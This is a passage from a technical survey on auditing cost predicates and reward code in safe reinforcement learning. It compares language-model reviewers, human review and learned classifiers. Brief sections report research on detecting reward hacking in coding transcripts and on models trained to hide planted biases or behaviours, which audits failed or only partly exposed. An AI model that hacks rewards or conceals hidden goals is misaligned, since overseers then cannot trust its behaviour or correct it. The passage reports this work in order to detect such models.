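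Watching a trained agent did not reliably correct the experts' judgement. They could train agents as often as they liked within the hour, and they tried about four rewards on average. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had passed over an earlier reward that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. In one case, an agent trained on the earlier reward scored about 138,000, and one trained on the submitted reward scored about 1,000.

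In a separate experiment without human participants, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. So if an engineer picks a cost predicate because one trained agent behaved well, that behavior may be due to the training settings as much as to the code.

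### Ranking behaviour instead of reading code

People may find it easier to say which of two behaviours they prefer than to predict behaviour from a formula. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, built a check on this idea. A person ranks a set of recorded behaviours, software ranks the same behaviours by their total reward, and a number called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

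$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 when the rankings fully agree and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other.

Their example is a driving reward like those in the previous section, with 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on 10% earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would prefer the parked car. The three outcomes and this policy form six pairs, and the two rankings disagree on one of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

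Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, using the task with food and water. In each round, participants saw two reward functions and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 behaviours. Given only the functions and the ranking, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and six did no better than chance. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". They chose correctly 93% of the time when they also saw each function's coefficient, and 95% when they saw a plot of the rankings as well.

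This is a large improvement, but the conditions were favourable. The "expert" ranking came from the task's true score, so it contained no human mistakes, and the participants didn't have to spend time producing it.

A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used human preferences and a harder task. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each. All participants could see the total reward that their weights gave to each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the landing pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but its true size is very uncertain because the standard errors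 were about 20 points in each group. The coefficient didn't save much work, as people tried about 44 sets of weights with it and 50 without it.

To apply the coefficient to a cost predicate, one could ask the rule's author to rank recorded drives from least to most unsafe, then compare that ranking with the predicate's total cost for each drive. In the three scenarios from the previous section, for example, the author might rank the near miss as least unsafe and the brief crossing and the forced entry as equally bad.

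| Predicate | Cost of near miss | Cost of brief crossing | Cost of forced entry | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.27 m instead of 0.30 m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Charges only for entering | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PROCO's final version (0.45 m) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The coefficient drops for the predicate with the wrong threshold, but it is perfect for the one that assigns a cost only on entering a hazard and the one with the wide margin. Like the ranking of whole episodes discussed earlier, it measures the order of the costs and not their size. Also asking the author on how many steps each drive breaks the rule would reveal the errors in all three predicates.

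## Can a language model do the review?

A second language model could take over some of the reading from people. One model writes the predicate. The other gets the rule text, the description of the observation and the code, and either accepts the code or objects and gives a reason. After an objection, the first model tries again or a person checks the code. Each review costs little, so it can run on every new version.

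A language model reviewing a predicate only reads the code and predicts what it would do, rather than writing tests for it. It can miss a faulty predicate or flag a correct one. Nobody seems to have measured how often it makes either error on cost predicates, so the evidence comes from reward code, general software and formal mathematics.

### Early critics of reward code

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a reviewer of this kind for Minecraft. GPT-4 writes a reward function and explains its plan in comments. A separate GPT-4 call, the Reward Critic, checks whether the code matches the comments, meets the requirements and takes the facts of the game into account. The writer can revise the function up to three times. The paper's example of an error the critic should catch is a penalty that looks for "magma" when the game's word is "lava". Such code runs normally but never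 penalises anything.

Agents found diamond ore in 40.5% of attempts with the critic and 35.1% without it. When the system also analysed failed attempts, the critic added 2.1 percentage points instead of 5.4. These are results of whole training runs, so they don't measure how many faults the critic caught or how many good functions it rejected.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement*, tested a critic based on GPT-4o by changing `reward -= ...` to `reward += ...` in the collision term, so that the function rewarded the agent for crashing. The critic corrected the sign. A competing method that revises the whole reward function from training results only adjusted the weights, even when the researchers stated in the prompt that the code contained errors.

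This is a single fault, and a critic that catches only half of all faults would pass such a test half the time. The critic's instructions also asked it to list possible reasons why the code had failed, so unlike a reviewer that reads a predicate before training, it didn't have to decide whether anything was wrong.

### Three measurements from 2026

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, March 2026) tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. The models had to judge whether the code met the written requirement. When asked only for a yes or no, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions on HumanEval. When also asked to explain any problem and write a fix, it rejected 73%. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the figure rose from 36% to 88%. Asking for a fix may suggest to the model that the code is wrong.

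*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, June 2026) examined mathematical problems translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. This is close to reviewing a predicate, because both tasks involve checking that a formal text means the same as an English one. Language models answered 552 questions, one for each of six kinds of error in each of 92 problems. Across six model settings, they caught 80% to 91% of the errors, but only 20% to 30% of their objections were right.

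The models had the most trouble when the translation seemed to contain the right parts but combined them wrongly. One statement, for example, required each number in a list to be larger than the one before and the last number to equal the first, which no list can satisfy. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, the best result for this kind of error was 0.18, compared with 0.51 for missing or extra assumptions. Some of this gap may reflect how common each kind was in the sample. In Push2, a reviewer would probably find it harder to spot "and" written for "or" than a dropped pillar clause.

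In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (November 2026), Dong studied faults that tests had missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept only those that passed the tests the model had seen. Of these, 110 failed a larger, hidden set of tests. GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another company, reviewed the 110 and a sample of 150 that passed all the tests.

| Study | Reviewer | Faults caught | Correct items rejected |
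|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, HumanEval | GPT-4o, yes or no only | 98% | 26% |
| Jin and Chen, HumanEval | GPT-4o, with explanation and fix | 100% | 73% |
| Jin and Chen, HumanEval | Claude Sonnet 4.5, yes or no only | 98% | 26% |
| Jin and Chen, HumanEval | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with explanation and fix | 99% | 36% |
| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning | 87% | about 35% |
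| Ammanamanchi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, without extended reasoning | 88% | about 70% |
| Dong | GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 11% | about 5% |
| Dong | GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30% | 16% |

The figures marked "about" are rough calculations from other published numbers. Most of the reviewers in the first two studies are well behind the best current models.

### Why do the detection rates differ so much?

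Much of the gap between 98% and 11% probably comes from the different kinds of faults used. Jin and Chen used known bugs, many of them planted, while Dong used mistakes that a model had made and a round of testing had missed. When Dong planted faults in other functions, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 90 of 92 over eight readings, compared with 33 of the 110 natural ones. The two sets came from different problems, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a reviewer's score on planted faults will overstate how many it catches in practice.

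Many of the natural faults were also hard to recognise from the text. Reviewers from three model families missed 57 of them in every reading. Two models rated these 57 cases and agreed that in 44 the specification left the correct behaviour open. Push2's pillar clause also leaves it open, because "very close" is undefined.

Dong had a model fill in the missing rule in 32 of these cases, and in 23 the new rule contradicted the hidden tests. The reviewer identified the fault in none of those 23 but in all of the other nine. These nine came from only five problems, so the result is only weak evidence for asking the rule's author instead of a model.

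The results also depend on which of the reviewer's objections count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 4% of the faults when Dong counted only objections serious enough to block the code, and 59% when Dong counted any objection. Counting any objection also raised false alarms from 3% to 34%.

The share of objections that are justified also depends on how many predicates are faulty. Suppose a reviewer catches 87% of faulty predicates and rejects 35% of correct ones. If 15 of 100 predicates are faulty, it raises about 13 justified objections and 30 false alarms, so about 30% of its objections are justified. If 50 are faulty, the share for the same reviewer is about 71%.

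A clear prompt can prevent some false alarms. Dong also had GPT-5.6 Terra review single steps of scientific programs. When the prompt presented the whole problem as the task, the reviewer rejected 69% of the correct steps over eight readings, sometimes because one step did not solve the whole problem. Naming the step in the prompt reduced this to 36%, but it also reduced the share of faults caught from 88% to 73%. For a cost predicate, the prompt should specify that the function only has to mark violations, and it should state any deliberate margin. Otherwise the reviewer could reasonably object to the 0.45-metre hazard zone that Xue and colleagues adopted.

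### What do more readings add?

A reviewer's answer can change from one reading to the next, so running it several times and counting any objection catches more faults. If every fault had the same 10.7% chance of being caught in each reading, and the readings were independent, eight readings would catch

$$1 - (1 - 0.107)^8 \approx 60\%$$

Dong measured 30%. The reviewer tended to catch and miss the same faults on each reading. The gains had slowed by the eighth reading, which still added about two points.

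Pooling 20 readings from three model families raised detection to 48%, but the reviewers then rejected 36% of the correct functions. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which told GPT-5.6 Terra to look for what the visible tests did not cover, worked better. Eight readings then caught 61% of the faults and rejected 37% of the correct functions. For Push2, the equivalent would be to give the reviewer the unit tests and ask which states they leave out. This might reveal that no test puts the goal in range.

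Showing the reviewer several samples together can also help. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had models look for cheating in coding-session transcripts that Claude Opus 4.5 had invented and software engineers had reviewed. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on detection when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it compared several.

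One could do the same with predicates by having the writer produce five versions and giving the reviewer all of them. If four use a hazard threshold of 0.90 and one uses 0.95, the reviewer would know to check the threshold. Nobody appears to have tested this on cost code, and comparing the versions can't expose a mistake that all five share.

### Objections that come with a state

A reviewer that objects too often is still useful if each objection is quick to check. The simplest way to ensure this is to accept an objection only if it comes with a concrete state, the value that the code supposedly returns there, and the value that the rule requires. Software can then run the state. Here are three invented objections to the Push2 predicate with the blind sector:

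| Objection | State | Claimed output | Required by the reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard zone is too wide | Hazard at 0.31 m, sector 0 | 1 | 0 | The code returns 0, so the software drops the objection |
| The slice leaves out one sector | Hazard at 0.10 m, sector 15 | 0 | 1 | The code returns 0, and the rule text requires 1 |
| The robot is too close to the box | Box at 0.20 m | 0 | 1 | The code returns 0, but the rule text doesn't mention the box |

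Running the predicate on the state disproves false claims about the code but not false claims about the rule, as in the last row, so a person still has to read the remaining objections. That person only has to judge one state for each objection, such as a robot 0.10 metres from a hazard with a cost of 0.

Jin and Chen's results suggest that requiring the reviewer to back up each objection with a state would remove many false alarms. They sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. The model claimed a logic error in 48% of them, often without a counterexample, and a boundary error in another 13%. A reviewer would struggle to find a state that supports most of these claims. In 26%, the model had misread the requirement or added one of its own, and a person would have to catch those.

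Dong ran a similar check on 20 correct functions that the reviewer had rejected. Another model extracted the inputs mentioned in each objection, and Dong ran them on the function and on a reference solution. In nine cases the outputs agreed on every input, and in another nine the objection gave no valid input. The outputs differed in the other two, so a person would have had to look at two objections instead of 20.

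A proposed fix can serve the same purpose. Jin and Chen ran the original code and the reviewer's fix on the same tests and overturned the rejection if, for example, both passed and behaved alike. On HumanEval, the average false-alarm rate across the five models fell from 55% to 16%, and the models accepted buggy code only slightly more often. This filter used the benchmark's own tests, which a new predicate wouldn't have, but an engineer could run both versions of a predicate on recorded states and inspect the states where they disagree.

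Other projects also separate raising an objection from deciding whether it is correct. In *RLAC* (2025), a method for training language models, a critic names a requirement that an answer probably breaks, and a separate validator decides whether it does. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers on about 10,000 Lean statements, including duplicates. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, and 398 of these came with a computer-verifiable proof that the formal statement was defective, such as specific numbers that make it false.

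### When the writer and the reviewer make the same mistake

A reviewer adds little if it misreads a rule the same way the writer did. Suppose each misreads 10% of rules. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same rule in 1% of cases. If the reviewer also misreads 60% of the rules that the writer gets wrong, this rises to 6%. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about reviewers from the same model family, and adds that a reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself.

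Different language models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, and found more agreement between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Two better models may make fewer mistakes, but they are more likely to share the ones that remain.

Using a different developer's model as the reviewer is a sensible precaution, though its benefit is uncertain. In Dong's experiment, a reviewer from the same model family as the writer caught 13 percentage points fewer faults over eight readings than GPT-5.6 Terra did. But the same-family reviewer's settings made it give nearly the same answer each time, so extra readings helped it less. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) also reports that its experiment can't separate the effect of a reviewer's independence from that of its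 ability.

Writing the rule in a second formal language helps a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) compared pairs of incorrect specifications that models had written for the same programming task. On HumanEval+, the two specifications had the same wrong meaning in 25% of pairs written in one language and 22% of pairs written in two. On another benchmark, the rate fell from 10% to 6%.

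None of these precautions helps if the mistake is in the material that both models read, such as the documentation page with the reversed radar formula. Even a writer and a reviewer from different companies would both take the formula from that page, so the reviewer would accept the faulty predicate.

The reviewer needs an independent way to work out the answer. Dong tested this with scientific reports, 25 of which contained a wrong result copied consistently into the log, the results file and the text. A program that traced each number to its source flagged none of them, because the numbers matched. The model reviewer flagged 23, usually after working out the result from the code. For Push2, the reviewer could get the simulator's source code, which contains the correct formula, or a recorded observation together with the true distances.

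## Is readable code audited more reliably than a learned classifier?

The reviewers in the last two sections could read the predicate's source code. A learned cost classifier serves the same purpose as the predicate, but it is a neural network, and its rule is spread over millions of numerical weights that an auditor can't read as code. An engineer can still run the classifier on test states, so the question is how much reading the rule adds to an audit.

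### Costs from comparing two texts

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* describes a predictor that puts both the rule and the situation into words and compares them:

1. GPT-3.5 shortens the rule text to a plain prohibition.
2. A hand-written program, the descriptor, fills in templates to describe the observation.
3. A small language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
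4. If the two embeddings are similar enough, the predicted cost is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the embedding of the rule, $h_c$, and that of the observation, $h_o$:

$$\hat{c} = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{h_c \cdot h_o}{\lVert h_c \rVert \, \lVert h_o \rVert} > T$$

The researchers set the threshold $T$ to 0.4 in a grid world with lava, water and grass, and to 0.55 in a robot task from Safety-Gymnasium. They also trained the small language model on pairs of rules so that two rules against the same thing would get similar embeddings.

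In the grid world, the predictor caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its flags were correct. Without the extra training, it caught only 86.6% of violations. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether each situation broke the rule, but agents trained on those answers did worse. Current models would probably answer much better, but querying a large model at every training step would be slow.

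Errors are hard to fix because one threshold has to work for every rule. For example, one rule might prohibit entering water, while another might give the robot magic shoes for lava and meadow but specify that it "cannot swim". The similarities below are invented.

| Situation | "Water is off-limits" | "You cannot swim" | Correct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a water tile | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Next to a water tile | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0 |

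With $T = 0.4$, the predictor wrongly flags a robot next to the water under the first rule. Raising $T$ to 0.5 removes that error but makes the predictor miss the violation of the second rule. Shortening both rules to "avoid water" would solve the problem, as long as GPT-3.5 gets the meaning right. In a harder grid-world layout, agents broke the rule 6.8 times per episode without the shortening step and 3.2 times with it.

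### Rules about a whole trajectory

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, built a classifier called TTCT for rules that depend on what happened earlier, such as a ban on stepping on grass after touching lava. (This is a different Dong from the one in the previous section.) One network encodes the trajectory, which is all the states and actions so far, and another encodes the rule text. Training makes a trajectory's embedding similar to those of the rules it breaks and dissimilar to those of other rules.

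If the similarity reaches a threshold, the predicted cost is 1. Otherwise, another network gives a graded cost between 0 and 1, which should be higher for actions that bring a violation closer. In one example, the rule allowed at most eight contacts with lava. The graded cost was almost zero on ordinary floor, rose when the agent stepped on lava, and peaked at the eighth contact.

TTCT caught 98.2% of violations, 80.8% of its flags were correct, and its overall accuracy was 98%. These figures imply that only about 8% of the tested pairs of trajectory and rule were violations, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been about 92% accurate. The threshold was also the best cut-off for what appear to be the same test results, which somewhat inflates the figures. They pool rules about counts, sequences, distances and arithmetic, so they don't show whether TTCT can distinguish between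 the rules that require a distance of 0.2 from a hazard and those that require 0.25.

Agents trained on TTCT's costs broke the rules less often than agents trained on hand-written checking functions. With one standard algorithm in the grid world, they broke the rule in 28% of episodes, compared with 61%, and earned the same reward. Most of the difference probably comes from TTCT's graded costs rather than its learned classifier, because without graded costs its agents broke the rule in 56% of episodes. The hand-written functions assigned a cost only at the violation, which ended the episode. An engineer could add graded costs to code too, for example by dividing the number of lava contacts so far by the number allowed.

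### Several agents at once

Similarity shows whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether one describes a breach of the other. "Lava is fine, but water is off-limits" also mentions lava, so a robot standing on lava could get a high score. Wang, Fang and colleagues, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, address this in SMALL, a system for teams of agents presented at a 2026 conference. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the rule and the description and answers whether the agent has broken the rule. The cost is

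$$\hat{c} = v \cdot \max(0, m)$$

where $v$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $m$ is a score that grows with the similarity.

In a navigation task with two four-legged robots, SMALL reduced the average cost from 22.4 to 5.8, while the reward fell only from 12.5 to 11.6. When the researchers dropped $v$ and used similarity alone, the cost was slightly lower, at 4.8, but the reward fell to 5.1. This suggests that many of the extra flags were mistaken. The paper reports rewards and violations but not the accuracy of the cost predictions, so it's unclear how many of the remaining violations came from wrong predictions and how many from imperfect training.

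An earlier version under the same title, *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2024), reports that agents trained on predicted costs occasionally did better than agents trained on the true ones. It suggests this happened because the predictor accepted some risky actions that broke the rule. The paper on the single-agent predictor attributes a similar result to the opposite error, in which the predictor flagged risky actions that were allowed. Neither paper tested its explanation. If the threshold were written in readable code, a reader could tell from the number whether the forbidden zone was too narrow or too wide.

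### Part of the classifier is ordinary code

The 2024 version prints the sentences its descriptor generates. A robot on lava gets "Agent is on a lava tile. Hazard detected!" and a robot beside lava gets a similar sentence ending in "Hazard nearby!" Hand-written code has already extracted the robot's location and what it is touching from the raw data, so the network mostly has to match the name of the hazard to the rule. This makes the high accuracy of the single-agent predictor, which also works from template sentences, less surprising.

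The same approach would be awkward for Push2. If the descriptor writes "the nearest hazard is 0.24 metres away" for State A and "the nearest hazard is 0.54 metres away" for State B, the sentences differ in one digit. Their embeddings are probably almost identical, so no similarity threshold would separate them reliably. The descriptor could instead write "the robot is inside a danger zone", but it would then have to compare the distance with 0.3 metres, which makes it a cost predicate itself. A wrong slice or a reversed radar formula would cause the same errors there.

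An auditor of such a system should therefore start with the descriptor and apply all the checks for generated code to it. The SMALL paper calls its descriptor brittle because a new observation format or sensor could break it. Removing the descriptor raised the cost from 5.8 to 9.6 and lowered the reward from 11.6 to 7.9.

### What can an auditor do with each?

| Check or repair | Code | Classifier |
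|---|---|---|
| Run labelled states and scenarios | Yes | Yes |
| Run property-based tests and searches | Yes | Yes |
| Read the rule clause by clause | Yes | No |
| Compare two versions | Line by line | By their outputs on many states |
| Fix a fault | Often one line | New training data, retraining and a full retest |
| Prove agreement with the rule | With a solver, if the code is simple | Impractical for networks of this size |
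| Find borderline states | Needs a margin derived from the comparisons | The similarity score is already there |

Testing works on both readable code and learned classifiers because it needs only inputs and outputs. For example, a test that moves the goal and checks that the cost stays the same would catch a network that has learned to flag the goal, just as it catches the faulty slice in code.

The two differ most in how they are repaired. To fix the blind radar sector in code, an engineer changes `obs[-48:-33]` to `obs[-48:-32]`, and anyone can see that nothing else has changed. If a classifier had the same blind spot, the engineer would have to collect states with hazards in that sector and retrain it. Retraining can change the output on any other state, so every earlier test result would be out of date.

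A solver would also struggle with TTCT, whose text encoder alone has about 110 million parameters, and it would still need the rule written as a formula to compare the model against. Language-model reviewers can't make sense of a file of weights either, though they can read a short function.

Classifiers have an advantage when the rule is vague. For a rule such as "don't crowd people", a network can learn from human-labelled examples and account for speed, direction and how many people are nearby. Code would need explicit numbers for all of these, and the numbers a language model wrote would be guesses.

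When a model guesses a threshold in code, the rule's author can see the guess and object to it, as with the 0.45 metres that the model chose for "very close" to a pillar in the Push2 function. In the navigation task of the 2024 SMALL paper, a typical rule tells robots to steer clear of blue circles. The simulator counts a violation when the robot's edge comes within 1 metre of a circle's centre, a distance that the rule doesn't mention. A classifier could be trained on this rule without anyone noticing the omission. A model asked to write code would have had to choose a number, which would have prompted someone to ask what the distance should be.

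Some predicates combine code with a network:

```python
def get_cost(image, robot):
    people = detect_people(image)
    return int(any(distance(robot, p) < 0.5 for p in people))
```

A reviewer can check the 0.5 metres and the comparison but not `detect_people`, which is a trained network. If the network fails to detect 5% of the people who stand too close, the predicate can miss those violations even though every visible line is correct. Predicates like this may become more common, because Xue and colleagues say the next step for PROCO is to extend it to visual tasks with models that handle both images and text.

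Even the current PROCO has a learned part. Its readable function labels states, and a network then learns from these labels which states lead to an unavoidable violation. Xue and colleagues checked this network by comparing it with one trained on many recorded violations. It almost never classified a state as safe when the other network classified it as unsafe. This check is useful, but it required the violation data that PROCO is designed to work without.

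### Does seeing inside a model help people notice its mistakes?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see how a model works, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that added up contributions from features such as floor area and number of bathrooms. Some saw the formula and others saw only its result. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

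The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. The researchers measured how far people's own estimates were from that price.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
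| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 999 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half got a warning about unusual apartments | Less without the warning, no significant difference with it |

People who saw a formula with only two features were the best at predicting the model's output. So they understood the model better but did less to correct its mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. The fourth experiment's results fit this explanation, because the gap disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms.

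In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula with eight features were the worst at predicting its output, worse even than people who saw no formula. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests. A long predicate with many clauses could overload a reviewer in the same way.

These experiments tested members of the public on one prediction at a time, while someone who audits a predicate usually knows how to program and must judge the whole function. The experiments are most relevant to reviewing individual states, for example after a failed test. If the screen shows a state together with the code and its output, the reviewer may check that the output follows from the code and forget to ask whether the rule allows the state. It may be safer to show only the state first, ask for a verdict, and then reveal the output. The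 third experiment supports this order, though only by comparison with the other experiments.

Seeing the formula did help the researchers themselves. They could tell from the large weight on bathrooms that the formula would misprice an apartment with too many, and they chose their test cases accordingly. They note that this would have been much harder with a black box. This supports the earlier advice to use the code to choose which states to test.

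### Looking inside a learned reward

Auditors can't read a network's rule, but they can try to find out what the network responds to. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) did this with reward networks in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained the networks directly on the true rewards, which should have made them more accurate than networks trained on human judgments.

In a small grid world, the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal square and 0 otherwise. The network received an image from before each move and one from after it. To see which pixels mattered, the researchers calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, and drew the results as a saliency map. The output barely depended on the first image, although that was the one showing where the goal was.

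This suggested to them that the network might have learned to return 1 whenever no goal was visible, because the agent covers the goal square when it reaches the goal. They tested this with handmade images. The output was wrongly close to 1 when the image had no goal, and wrongly close to 0 when it had two goals and the agent was on one of them.

The network learned a similar shortcut in Seaquest, an Atari game, where it relied on the score display. The score changes at the same moment as the reward, so it reveals the reward directly. In Breakout, another Atari game, the display updates one step after the reward, and the network tracked the ball instead.

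A cost classifier could learn such shortcuts too. If the drivers in the recorded data usually braked inside a hazard, a network trained on it might learn to flag braking. A saliency map would show that the motion sensors affect the cost, and a test that varies only those sensors would confirm it. A map averaged over many states could also reveal a blind sector, because one of the 16 hazard readings would have almost no effect on the cost.

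Michaud and colleagues used the maps to form hypotheses, then tested them with hand-made inputs. Several other inspection methods performed poorly. Even a correct map isn't enough to predict what an agent will do. The goal-hiding shortcut gave badly wrong rewards in a grid with two goals, yet agents trained on it there did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In a world with an object that deletes all the goals, an agent trained on the same shortcut would learn to head straight for that object. Michaud and colleagues warn that their methods could create a "false sense of security", because the methods can find problems but aren't guaranteed to.

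Written as code, the shortcut would be a single line, `return 0 if goal_visible else 1`. A reader would need no map to see what it does. It is less certain that the reader would realise it's wrong, because participants in the experiment by Siu and colleagues judged only 45% of formulas correctly.

### Newer tools for auditing networks

More recent work has made networks somewhat easier to inspect, though mostly language models and their reward models. *Diff Mining* (2026) offers a rough equivalent of comparing two versions of a file by looking for words that a model favours more after additional training than before. One test used a language model that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer and then trained to hide this. The words that stood out included "Kotlin", a programming language, and "chocolate". Both matched planted claims, such as that recipes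 score higher with chocolate in them.

This is impressive for a model trained to conceal what it had learned. But an auditor learns only where to look from "chocolate", and the researchers already had the list of claims to match it with. An auditor who sees a line of code change from `0.90` to `0.85` needs no further explanation of what changed.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that standard techniques detected none of the concealed behaviour in a model with a hidden bias, partly because questioning the model never revealed it. A cost classifier isn't trained to conceal anything, so it should be easier to audit. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a clean inspection as proof that the classifier has no hidden bias.

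The method in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, mentioned earlier, relies on a reward model's internal activity, which threshold code doesn't have. To find training examples for its auditor network, the method looks for answers that score higher than a preferred answer but produce internal activity that differs from the preferred answer's in an unusual direction. Someone also has to check the auditor, because it is another learned classifier.

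### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares how well people audit code and a classifier for the same rule. The papers on learned costs instead compare agents trained on true costs with agents trained on predicted ones. PROCO's functions had to flag all 100 recorded violations for each task to pass its check, while the two learned predictors caught about 98%, but these figures don't show which approach is audited more reliably because the tasks, rules and test data were different.

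There are good reasons to expect engineers to audit code more reliably than a learned classifier when the rule is about measurable quantities, such as the hazard clause in Push2. Most of these reasons concern the tools engineers can use on code, for example to check it with a solver or repair a fault without changing anything else. There is much weaker evidence that people catch more faults just because they can read the rule, and the apartment experiments suggest the opposite.

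A direct test could extend the planted-fault review experiment outlined earlier. Dong and colleagues wrote a checking function by hand for each of their more than 200 rules, so a large set of rules with both code and a classifier already exists. An experimenter could take 40 of those rules and plant a fault in each of 20 functions. To give the classifiers the same faults, the experimenter would train each one on the labels produced by that rule's function, faulty or not.

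Reviewers would then get the rule text and one of these, assigned at random:

- the source code, and the ability to run it on any state
- the same function with the source hidden, so that they can only run it
- the classifier, with the ability to run it and to see saliency maps

The group that cannot see the source code matters most. Its members would judge the same function as the first group, so any difference between the two groups' results would come from the first group being able to read the code.

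Each reviewer should accept or reject the function within a fixed time, and a reviewer who rejects it should give a state on which it is wrong. The experimenter would again report both detections and false alarms. Requiring a state keeps lucky guesses out of the detection rate. It also prevents real errors that reviewers find in a classifier from being counted as false alarms, since even a classifier trained on correct labels will make a few errors.

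Each group would need about 135 independent judgments of faulty functions to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 65% by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference). If every reviewer judges ten functions, half of them faulty, each group needs at least 27 reviewers, and more in practice because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Researchers could first run the same test, with the same three conditions, on language models at little cost.

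## How much error is left after the checks?

A predicate can pass every check in the previous sections and still be wrong on some states. An engineer can estimate the remaining error by testing the predicate on a random sample of states, or by planting faults in copies of it and counting how many the checks catch. Running several checks also helps, but less if they tend to miss the same faults.

### What a clean sample proves

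Suppose a predicate misses a share $p$ of all violations, and an engineer tests it on $n$ violations drawn independently at random. The chance that it flags all of them is $(1-p)^n$. If it does, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A clean run on 100 violations therefore leaves room for 3% missed violations. The same bound works for wrongful flags, with safe states in place of violations. If the predicate misses some of the samples, the bound is higher:

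| Misses in the sample | 100 violations | 300 violations | 1,000 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

So the first Walker2d function, which missed 2 of 100 recorded violations, may have had a true miss rate of 6%.

Sampling can't practically show that a predicate has a very low error rate. Showing that it misses at most one violation in a billion would take about three billion clean samples. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't measure the reliability of life-critical software.

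The bound is also weaker for each part of a rule than for the whole. If only 5 of the 100 violations involve a pillar alone, a clean run shows only that the predicate misses less than 45% of such violations. Repetition in the data also weakens the bound. If the 100 samples come from ten drives, with almost identical steps within each drive, the engineer has closer to ten samples, which give a bound of 26%.

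### Tuning on the test samples

The calculation assumes that the samples had no influence on the code. This doesn't hold for PROCO, where Xue and colleagues use the same 100 violations to request new versions for up to ten rounds. A version may pass partly because the model has adjusted it to those particular samples.

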